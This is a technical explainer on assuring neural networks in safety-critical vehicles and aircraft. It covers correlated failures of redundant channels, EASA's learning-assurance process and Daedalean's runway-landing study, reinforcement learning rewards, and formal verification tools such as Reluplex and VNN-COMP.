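More generally, if each channel fails at a rate λ per hour and a fraction β of its failures is shared, both fail together at a rate of about βλ + λ². With λ at 10⁻⁴, the car meets its target only if β is below about 0.0009, meaning that fewer than one failure in 1,000 is shared. If each channel fails a tenth as often and β stays the same, the independent part, λ², falls by a factor of 100, but the shared part, βλ, falls only by a factor of 10.

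To show with 95 per cent confidence that β is that low, engineers would have to observe about 3,300 failures of one channel, with the other still working every time. At one failure per 10,000 hours, this would take 33 million hours, slightly longer than testing the whole car would take.

A shorter test can be misleading. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

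### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. In the 1970s and 1980s, many engineers hoped that these separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson, at the universities of Virginia and California, tested that assumption.

Knight and Leveson's students wrote 27 programs, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor, and to report 240 intermediate results. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. They received 15 sets of sample data for debugging, and each program then had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson ran the accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared every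 result with that of a separate, heavily tested program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs. One Californian program failed in only 97 of the million tests, and one Virginian program also failed in 94 of those 97.

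Some of the shared errors were misunderstandings of geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The specification was not to blame, and had already been corrected after an earlier experiment.

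### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, with a six-page specification, small programs and too few acceptance tests. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

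Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on an average of only 0.07 per cent of inputs, far below the published failure rates from the critics' experiments. The students had tested their programs themselves before the acceptance tests. The specification was short because it left out algorithms, which gave the programmers more freedom to differ, whereas the critics' most recent experiment had a 64-page specification that prescribed many of them.

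The critics also reported that their own programs contained few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. One of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in a NASA experiment that tested independence statistically, using 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected it.

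The critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines are a poor substitute for flight software, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. But nobody had shown that a more careful process would make failures independent. A programmer with more than ten years' professional experience had made errors that coincided with those of a student with no professional experience.

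Voting also helped in the experiment. A majority of three programs failed on about 0.004 per cent of inputs, about an eighteenth of the single-program rate. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about 0.0001 per cent. Different channels can therefore be well worth having even when multiplying their failure rates greatly underestimates the risk of a shared failure.

### Why separate designs fail on the same inputs

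Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a probability model of these joint failures. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who never meet can still go wrong in the same places. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

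E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that the channels fail together if their failures are independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Channels developed independently therefore fail independently only in that unlikely case.

The motorway car shows how large the second term can be. It encounters a stationary obstacle in one hour out of 100. Suppose that two networks each miss 1 per cent of these obstacles and make no other errors, so that each fails once in 10,000 hours. Suppose also that, when an obstacle is present, their misses are independent. Both then miss one obstacle in 10,000, or one every million hours. This is the same 10⁻⁶ per hour calculated earlier with 1 per cent of failures shared, although these networks have no common fault. Joint failures are this frequent because both networks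 can fail only in the hours with obstacles. If some obstacles are also harder to recognise than others, the rate is higher still.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to programs developed by different methods. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the difficulties of an input for the two methods, the probability that both programs fail is

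E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It can be negative if inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other, and the pair then does better than independent channels would. This is the theoretical case for combining a camera, which works poorly in glare, with a radar, which works poorly near large metal structures. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a negative covariance is unlikely, but the Eckhardt-Lee result is the worst case even without one.

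### How similar are the errors of different networks?

The runway study by Paul and colleagues gives some evidence about the effect of varying the training data. It tested five networks of the same design, trained on images from different conditions. The figures are mean squared errors, and the middle column gives the range across morning, afternoon and overcast images.

| Training images | Error in daylight | Error at night |
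|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3–4.7 | 103 |
| Afternoon | 3.3–3.9 | 69 |
| Overcast | 1.2–3.9 | 78 |
| Night | 58–71 | 22 |
| All four conditions | 2.7–3.7 | 16 |

An engineer who combined the morning, afternoon and overcast networks would have three separately trained channels that all work well by day and all fail at night. Even the network trained only on night images did much worse at night than the other specialists did in their own conditions, which suggests that night images are inherently harder, as some inputs are in Eckhardt and Lee's model. These results are averages, so they do not show whether the networks err on the same individual images or in the same direction. If their errors point in different directions, comparing their outputs could at least detect that something is wrong.

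Shared errors have been measured more directly in language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 of them in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even across different companies and designs. Answering test questions is very different from finding obstacles, so the figure does not apply to cars. Correlated errors could still be a problem for voting systems, because two channels that agree on a wrong answer will outvote a third that is right.

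Cost used to be the main argument against building several versions. Training another network mostly takes computing time, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of ordinary programs again because language models write them cheaply. But these versions are not necessarily different from one another, especially if one language model writes them all.

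### A second channel that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. Channel A is complex and will fail occasionally. Channel B performs only the essential safety function and is so simple that it may contain no faults. Engineers estimate how often A fails and how likely B is to be imperfect, meaning that it would fail at some point.

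Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, set out the argument and extend it to systems that run continuously. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

P(A and B both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

Multiplication is valid here because B's perfection is a fixed fact about its design. If engineers know A's failure probability, learning that B has a flaw somewhere does not change the chance that A fails on the next demand. Learning that B has just failed would change it, because B's failure suggests that the demand was a hard one. If A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, both fail with a probability of at most

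10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per demand.

This is a pessimistic bound, since it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

The same formula works with an hourly failure rate for A. If the learned controller in the motorway example fails once in 10,000 hours and the simple channel has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the car just meets its target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. It takes 30,000 failure-free hours to show the learned controller's rate with 95 per cent confidence, a thousandth of the hours needed to show that the whole car meets its target.

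The argument works only if B can prevent the accident alone, whatever A does. "Perfect" must also cover every situation in the operating domain and every part of the channel that could fail, or engineers must account for the remaining parts separately. Burns and Littlewood apply the argument only to whether a program finishes its calculation before the deadline. They assume that the deadlines are right and treat other kinds of failure elsewhere.

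The two estimates must not depend on a common assumption either. Suppose an assessor sees a one in 1,000 chance that the requirements omit a hazard, which the tests would then omit too. If they do, A fails on one demand in ten and B is certainly imperfect. If they don't, both are perfect. On average A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, so the product is again 10⁻⁷. But the correct probability of a joint failure is

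10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ × 1 = 10⁻⁴ per demand,

if B fails whenever A does. The second channel adds nothing. Burns and Littlewood argue that timing mostly avoids this problem, because engineers can measure A's timing and calculate B's by methods with no common assumptions.

They judge that a one in 1,000 chance of imperfection, and perhaps even one in 10,000, is reasonable for a simple channel with good analysis tools and testing. As a reason for caution, they cite a supposed proof about message timing on the CAN bus, which connects the computers in a car. Researchers published it in 1994, and engineers used it to verify at least 20 million cars before others found a flaw in 2007. The flaw would not have caused missed deadlines, but it went unnoticed through years of industrial use.

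The argument suits train-protection logic better than obstacle detection. A braking rule may be perfect, but a radar that misses one obstacle in 10,000 is not, and neither is any channel that depends on it. Engineers then have two fallible channels again and need to know how often both fail together.

### Three cameras on a runway

The hypothetical runway system has a camera on the aircraft's nose and one on each wing. Each camera's images pass through a filter that rejects unfamiliar ones, then go to that camera's own network. The flight management system combines the three networks' estimates of the aircraft's position and heading and sends steering commands to the autopilot. It must report a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. At ten cycles a second, that would take one second, and an aircraft rolling at 60 m/s would travel 60 metres in that time.

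Paul and colleagues added the redundancy because a single network cannot detect when its answer to a familiar-looking image is wrong. Three cameras protect against a broken camera or a dirty lens, but much less against night or fog, when all three have poor images of the runway. If two networks make the same error, the alarm does not sound, because it is specified to sound only when all the estimates disagree.

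The study leaves open whether the three networks would differ in design or training. Its tests used only simulated images from the right wing, so they provide no rate of joint failure. Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a "simple notional example" and list the failure probability of a trained model among the unanswered questions. The design illustrates where engineers could catch a network's errors, but there is no evidence yet that it would catch enough of them to meet the requirements for a catastrophic failure condition.

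### Cameras in one channel, radar and lidar in the other

Mobileye, the company behind the RSS rules for following distance, designed a driving system with two perception channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each builds its own model of the car's surroundings, and the company claims that either could support driving alone. It also claims that this design greatly reduces testing, because each channel needs only about the square root of the hours that the combined system would need. For the motorway target of one fatal crash in 10 million hours, each channel could then fail about once every 3,200 hours.

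That calculation requires the failures to be nearly independent. Mobileye's 2017 paper on RSS sets a slightly weaker condition, that both channels fail together at most *c* times as often as independent channels would. If the motorway car's channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, *c* can be no more than 10. If 1 per cent of their failures are shared, *c* is about 100.

According to the paper, the sensors have different weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras more than radar, while irrelevant metal objects cause more errors in radar than in cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects and the lidar tends to report objects that are not there. These differences are a plausible physical reason to expect fewer shared failures than between two camera networks, but they do not give a value for *c*. A dark wooden pallet on the road at night could be hard for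 all three sensors to detect, because it is difficult to see and reflects little laser light or radar. The channels also share the brakes and may share a map.

In 2020 Mobileye released a video of a car driving through Jerusalem for more than 20 minutes using cameras alone. The drive shows that the camera channel can handle city traffic, but it is too short to reveal failures that occur once in 10,000 hours, let alone measure how often both channels fail together.

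Waymo's cars carry the same three kinds of sensor, but trained networks combine their data. This can make detection more accurate, because a faint radar echo and a blurred shape in a camera image may together be enough to identify an obstacle. However, an error in these networks can affect the result even if every sensor has detected the obstacle.

When two separate channels disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so each disagreement reveals an error. In a fleet of 1,000 motorway cars, with two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, this would happen about once every five hours when all the cars are driving. Engineers could quickly learn what causes these errors and how often each channel fails. Shared errors are harder to find because the channels may agree on the wrong answer. Knight and Leveson raised this problem with earlier experiments that had treated two programs as correct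 whenever their outputs matched.

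## Train the network so that it can be judged

Monitors and redundant channels lower the reliability that the learned controller needs, but engineers still have to know how often it fails. EASA calls the development steps that produce evidence of this "learning assurance" and sets them out in its concept paper. The paper is guidance, not law, but EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* makes it the basis for future rules.

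### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers usually picture development as a V. They work down one side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up the other side, testing larger and larger parts. EASA's process for machine learning joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, developers collect data, train a network and verify it on their own computers. In the second, they convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. Werner and colleagues note that EASA sets objectives for these steps without specifying tools or methods. An industry standard, ED-324, is meant to add detail to the process.

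*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a joint study by the Swiss company Daedalean and the FAA that followed most of these steps. The study's system uses a single camera to guide a small aircraft towards a runway. One network finds the runway in the image. A second estimates six quantities that describe the runway's outline, and conventional code uses these and the runway's known width to calculate the aircraft's position.

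The first step is to write requirements for the network and its data. The second network had to handle runways between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away, in images within stated ranges of brightness, contrast and sharpness. Developers also specify how accurate the labels must be and how they will trace each image to its source. Specialists review the resulting list, which links each data requirement to part of the operating domain. If the list omits a condition, the network can pass every later step without being exposed to it.

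### Collecting and labelling images

Daedalean collected more than 200,000 images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States. Trained annotators marked the runway in each image, which took about 20 seconds per image, or about 1,100 hours in total. The developers added 30,000 computer-generated images, and cropped, rotated and recoloured the training images to produce about 100 million examples. Altered copies help a network cope with small variations but don't expose it to new runways.

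The company stored every file permanently, with a digital fingerprint of the files it came from, so that an assessor could trace a trained network back to the original flight recordings. A separate team labelled the data. The developers inspected a random sample from each batch and could accept or reject the batch, but not correct it themselves.

Label errors limit what a test can show. In the motorway example, the network is allowed to miss one obstacle in 2,500 if the monitor catches 99 per cent of its errors. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the labels are less reliable than the network has to be. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one label in 2,500 is wrong, inspectors would have to check 7,500 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes. Engineers can also review every image on which the network and the label disagree, but this does not reveal obstacles that both the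 network and the annotator missed.

### Keeping the test data separate

Developers divide the images into three sets. Training adjusts the network's weights to fit the training set. Developers then use the validation set to compare versions of the network and choose one. They use the test set only to judge the final version, because a version chosen for its results on certain images will probably do worse on others.

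EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the training and validation sets. This requirement is too weak for video if developers apply it frame by frame, since two frames a fraction of a second apart are almost the same image. Daedalean's validation results show how much the division of the data matters. The table gives errors in one of the six quantities, the distance in the image between the runway's near end and the point where its sides would meet.

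| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95 per cent of errors below (pixels) | Errors within the network's stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames from the training approaches | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Whole approaches left out, Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Whole approaches left out, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Whole approaches left out, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Whole runways left out | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

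The median error on new runways was more than ten times the error on random frames. Testing only on random frames would not have revealed this. The last column shows how many errors fell within the network's own uncertainty margin. About 68 per cent should, but on new runways only 27 per cent did, so the network was most overconfident where its errors were largest. These are example figures from partway through training. Balduzzi and colleagues also found larger errors on new runways in their later analysis, and concluded that the network had memorised some features of the runways it was trained on.

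Because the system was still at the design stage, the validation images were used instead of a separate labelled test set. Those images had also guided the design, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

### Checking coverage of the operating domain

EASA asks for data that are complete, with examples from every part of the operating domain, and representative, with each condition as frequent as in service. One way to check completeness is to divide the range of each condition into intervals, which splits the domain into cells, and count the cells that contain data. Daedalean divided three measures of the aircraft's position into ten intervals each, and about 700 of the resulting 1,000 cells contained at least one image. Most of the empty cells were for positions that are dangerous to fly in, such as a steep approach from well to one side. The company also had no images of desert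 surroundings and too few from bad weather.

The 70 per cent figure depends on the size of the cells, and it counts a cell with one image as covered. With more conditions, there are soon more cells than developers could fill. EASA instead asks them to evaluate the network's performance for every pair of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each make 45 pairs, each with nine combinations of values, or 405 combinations in total. These would include low sun on a wet road, but not low sun on a wet road with worn lane markings.

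Many features of an image, such as the background behind a runway, do not fit into a list of conditions. The European research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) studied methods for checking whether data are complete in such cases. One method compresses each image to two or three numbers and plots them so that engineers can look for gaps. The data can still have gaps that the plot does not show, because the compression discards most of the image. Another method measures how similar the training and test images are. According to EASA, the project found that developers must assess completeness case by case with several methods, usually with a great deal of expert judgement. EASA planned to use the project's later results to refine its guidance on generalisation and robustness.

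Representative data can contain too few examples of rare conditions. Suppose 1 per cent of the motorway car's obstacles appear in low sun on a wet road. A representative test with 7,500 obstacles would include 75 of these. If the network misses none of the 7,500, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 2,500 overall, but only that it misses fewer than about one in 25 in low sun on a wet road. If they test 3,000 more obstacles in those conditions without a miss, they can lower that limit to about one in 1,000. When they calculate the overall failure rate, they must then give the rate in those conditions a weight of 1 per cent.

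### Training and verifying the network

Balduzzi and colleagues describe the training of the runway detector as four experiments. In the first, the error on the training images fell while the error on the validation images rose, a sign that the network was memorising its examples. In the second, the developers simplified the network and varied the images more, but it did poorly on both sets. In the third, they changed how quickly training adjusted the weights, which narrowed the gap between the two errors. In the fourth, they varied the images further and made the adjustments smaller, which brought both errors down to the goal. The evidence from this step is the error curves, the settings and random numbers behind each run, and the reason for each change.

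Verification starts with the test set. EASA warns that developers who change the network because of poor results may need a new test set. The developers then add small disturbances, such as camera noise, to the inputs and check that the outputs stay nearly the same. They also test the network with snow and fog, inputs from outside the operating domain, and inputs built to mislead it. Mathematical proofs can cover some of this work, although EASA considers them limited to small regions around particular inputs.

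EASA also wants developers to repeat the training with slightly different data or starting weights. If the resulting networks behave very differently, good results from one give little reason to trust the next version.

Averages can hide systematic errors, so Daedalean examined the images with the largest errors. Some showed runways that were very far away or very close. Others had been labelled incorrectly, and the network's output was correct.

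### Verifying it again on the aircraft's computer

Developers often have to shrink a network to fit it on the aircraft's computer. They may remove some connections or round each weight to one of 256 values. They also replace the software that runs the network. Any of these changes can alter its outputs, so EASA asks developers to repeat the test on the converted network and explain any difference. They then test it on the real computer, connected to the sensors, and check that it produces its outputs in time. Existing aviation guidance covers several kinds of chip but not graphics processors, which EASA says need their own guidance.

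If conversion changes one answer in 10,000, a test set of 2,000 images will probably not show it. But comparing two versions of a network does not require labels, so engineers can run both on millions of images and study the ones where the outputs differ.

### What a test result guarantees

EASA asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how far the error rate in service may exceed the error rate in development. One kind of bound uses the training data and a measure of the network's flexibility called the VC dimension, *d*. With *N* independent training examples and confidence 1 − δ, the difference is less than

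√[(*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ))/*N*].

A small image network has about two million weights. If *d* is also two million, limiting the difference to 0.1 percentage points takes about 35 trillion examples. EASA accepts that such bounds are usually too loose for neural networks.

A test set gives a much better bound because the network's flexibility no longer matters. Hoeffding's inequality states that, for *n* independent test examples, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by ε or more is at most

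2e^(−2*n*ε²).

Setting this to 5 per cent with ε = 0.001 gives *n* = ln 40/(2 × 0.001²), or about 1.8 million examples. If developers compare 1,000 finished networks on the same test set and want the bound to hold for all of them, they need about 5.3 million examples.

At ten images a second, the motorway car records 1.8 million images in 51 hours, but successive images are not independent. If engineers count each obstacle once, and the car meets one every 100 hours, collecting 1.8 million obstacles takes about 184 million hours of driving. Even if the network missed none of them, Hoeffding's inequality would only show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, or fewer than one miss per 100,000 hours. Without a monitor, that limit is 100 times the rate the safety target allows for all fatal crashes.

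Hoeffding's inequality needs so many examples because it has to hold even for an error rate near 50 per cent, where results vary most. If a network makes no errors in testing, the failure-free calculation reaches the same limit of one in 1,000 with only 3,000 obstacles. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for ordinary accuracy, for example to check whether a network that misses 2 per cent of distant obstacles in testing will miss about the same percentage in service.

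### Daedalean's flight tests

On 31 March 2021, Daedalean demonstrated its landing system to FAA staff in Florida, using a Cessna 182 with a camera under the right wing. The aircraft made about 20 approaches in two flights, some to runways that were in the training data and some to runways that were not.

On the first approach, the system mostly agreed with satellite navigation to within 0.3 degrees. On one new runway it gave good guidance on two of four approaches. On the other two it also detected a parallel runway, could not identify the right one and gave no guidance. It lost the runway for a few seconds when the pilot turned sharply, because its prototype computer could search for runways only once every 1.4 seconds. Between airports it briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway. On the second flight, a slightly wrong runway width in the database made it underestimate the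 aircraft's distance and height. FAA pilots reported that in the evening they could see a runway that the system had not detected, although some of these approaches were in darker conditions than it was designed for.

Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the system had performed well and that they understood its failures. The tests show that a camera and neural networks can guide an aircraft towards a runway, including one the networks have not seen before, but not how reliably they can do so. Even 20 perfect approaches would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate was below about one in seven. The team had also switched off the unfinished check for unfamiliar images.

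The study's hazard assessment rated unnoticed wrong guidance as major if a pilot is watching and catastrophic if the aircraft lands itself. The first product, Avidyne's PilotEye, was less ambitious than either use, as it applies Daedalean's networks to detecting other aircraft. Avidyne applied to certify it at level C in December 2021, according to the supplier's text in Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. AIN's promotional article *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) still reported that civil aviation had no certified safety-critical system based on AI. Paul and colleagues studied runway guidance at level A in 2026, using a hypothetical system.

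### Similar processes outside aviation

The University of York's AMLAS method, short for "assurance of machine learning for use in autonomous systems", has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. They resemble EASA's steps, but each stage also produces part of a written argument that links the evidence to a safety claim. This makes it easier to notice gaps, such as when a developer has a high accuracy figure but no reason to believe that the test images resemble real road scenes.

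The 2024 specification ISO/PAS 8800 extends the car industry's two main safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to AI. Engineers following it derive the network's requirements from the vehicle's, manage the data through collection, labelling and later changes, and plan how to monitor the network in service. The manufacturer still has to decide what error rate is acceptable and justify it.

### What changes with reinforcement learning

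In June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to aircraft that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). EASA accepted comments on the draft until 12 August.

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from simulated driving instead of labelled images that developers can inspect and divide. They therefore have to control and record the simulator, the starting situations and the reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to this kind of training and demonstrates the adapted method on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without colliding, which is a far simpler task than motorway driving.

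A reward that looks sensible can still favour unsafe driving. Suppose the motorway car earns one point per kilometre and loses 10,000 points for a fatal crash. Driving at 100 km/h instead of 90 earns ten more points an hour, so the faster speed scores better as long as it adds less than one fatal crash per 1,000 hours. That rate is 10,000 times the safety target of one per 10 million hours. To match the target, the penalty would have to be 100 million points, but a policy close to the target would crash so rarely in simulation that training would hardly ever apply the penalty.

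A policy's training experience depends on how it drives. If it learns early to stay in the right-hand lane, it gains little experience of the others. As it improves, it has fewer near-collisions, so its recent experience contains fewer emergencies to learn from. Developers can check the coverage of a fixed set of images once, before training, but with a policy they have to check which situations it gets into after training. They also have to test it in situations that it would normally avoid but that another driver could force on it. They have to repeat these checks after retraining, because the new policy may drive into different situations.

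A test of the policy has to count whole journeys or encounters, not single decisions. In a simulator, drawing each starting situation at random makes these independent. 1.8 million one-minute encounters amount to about 31,000 hours of simulated driving, which a large group of computers can finish in days. The bound applies to the simulator's mix of situations, and to real roads only as far as the simulator matches them.

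## Prove what can be proved about the network

A proof about a network can cover every input in a stated region, including inputs that engineers have not tested. Engineers look for such proofs with a program called a verifier, which checks whether the network's output stays within a specified set for every input in the region. They might check, for example, whether a collision-avoidance network always recommends a turn when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

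The verifier searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in the region whose output falls outside the set. If it finds one, anybody can check it by running the network once. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time before doing either.

### A network with two neurons

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons (rectified linear units). Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs, passes on the sum if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their verifier with a network small enough to check by hand:

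*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method is to calculate a range for each neuron in turn. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property, although the property is true. The method ignores the connection between *h*₁ and *h*₂ and adds their maximums, even though *h*₁ reaches 1 only when *x* is 1, and *h*₂ only when *x* is −1. In a deep network, each layer starts from the loose ranges of the layer before, and the errors usually grow.

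Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact answer. If *x* is positive or zero, *h*₂ is zero and *y* equals *x*. If *x* is negative, *h*₁ is zero and *y* equals −*x*. In both cases *y* is at most 1, so the property holds.

Each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

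Better bounds can make some splits unnecessary. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines cancels *x* and leaves 1, which proves that *y* is at most 1 without splitting. Many modern verifiers carry lines like these through the whole network and split only where the resulting bounds are still too loose.

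### The ACAS Xu networks

The networks that Stanford researchers trained to replace the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance table suit this kind of analysis because they have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning. These are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the two speeds. Each network outputs scores for five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The 45 networks have 300 ReLU neurons each, and each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

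These networks were a prototype. Katz and colleagues wrote that development of ACAS Xu itself had focused on the table. As far as the published standards show, certified ACAS X equipment also uses tables, so proofs about the networks are not evidence about that equipment.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. It lets a neuron's output temporarily differ from the value its input requires, then fixes these mismatches one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only after fixing it five times. After it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds on the remaining neurons' values often determined which case applied to each.

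Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these six:

| Property | Result | Time for the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked | 8 hours |
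| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |

Altogether, 171 checks produced 130 proofs and 36 violations, with five unresolved. Katz and colleagues judged 35 of the violations acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the other aircraft is far away. In those cases the property was stricter than it needed to be. The remaining violation was a real error, because the network's advice disagreed with the table. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network, after which the old proofs would no longer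 apply.

The size of the region also affects how long a proof takes. For one input, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that changing the measurements by up to 0.01 (on the network's own scale) could not alter the advisory. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours.

### How far the tools have come

Verifiers have become much faster since then. The organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition, run the tools on the same problems with equally expensive hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The problems included the strong-turn property that Reluplex had left open.

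The competition's main track had 3,373 problems on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. Average time limits ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes across problem sets. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

This percentage depends heavily on the choice of problems. Nearly a third came from one set with networks of about 4,000 parameters, and the two best tools solved all of it. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, but some of these allowed only a single pixel of the image to change.

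The results for traffic signs were much worse. Each problem was to determine whether small changes to a photograph of a sign could change the network's answer. α,β-CROWN had up to eight minutes for each of the 45 problems, and it found 36 counterexamples but never proved that a network's answer would stay the same. Two of the three networks had classified more than 95 per cent of the German test images correctly, so high accuracy did not make them robust to small changes.

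Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this does not solve the problem either. One such network classified 83.5 per cent of 10,000 small photographs correctly. For 66 per cent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stayed correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For another network, which had to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. Classifying photographs differs from detecting obstacles, but these results fall far short of the one miss in 2,500 that the motorway example allows even with a good monitor.

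### From one decision to the whole loop

A network can give the right advisory too late. The ACAS Xu proof shows that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when an approaching aircraft is straight ahead and 1,500 to 1,800 feet away. At the speeds the proof covers, the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more and would meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. To show that the aircraft avoid each other, engineers have to analyse the sequence of decisions leading up to this point.

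Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states, such as positions and speeds, and uses a verifier to find every output the network could produce in that set. A model of the vehicle's motion then gives the set of states one time step later, and the process repeats. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) divides the possible states into cells and finds every advisory the network could give somewhere in each cell. It then assumes the network could give any of those advisories anywhere in the cell. The resulting set includes every state the modelled aircraft could reach and some they could not, so if it contains no collision, the modelled aircraft cannot collide. In all of the paper's experiments, the set eventually stopped changing, so the analysis did not have to stop at an arbitrary time.

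Overestimates can grow quickly from step to step. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre from the centre of its lane, and in every step the network halves the distance:

*e*ₙₑₓₜ = *e* − *u*, where *u* = *e*/2.

After ten steps the car is within a millimetre of the centre. But an analysis that uses only the ranges of *e* (−1 to 1) and *u* (−0.5 to 0.5) puts the next offset between −1.5 and 1.5. The range grows by half in every step, so after ten steps the analysis allows the car to be up to 58 metres from the centre.

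The remedy is to keep track of how *u* depends on *e*, as the straight lines did in the two-neuron network. If a verifier proves that *u* is always within 5 centimetres of *e*/2, then the next offset is within 5 centimetres of half the current one. The range of possible offsets therefore shrinks at each step towards 10 centimetres either side of the centre.

Tighter bounds take more computation. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) describes this as a trade-off that all recent methods face, and tightens the bounds by dividing the starting set into smaller parts. ARCH-COMP, a separate annual competition, has a category for these closed loops, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025).

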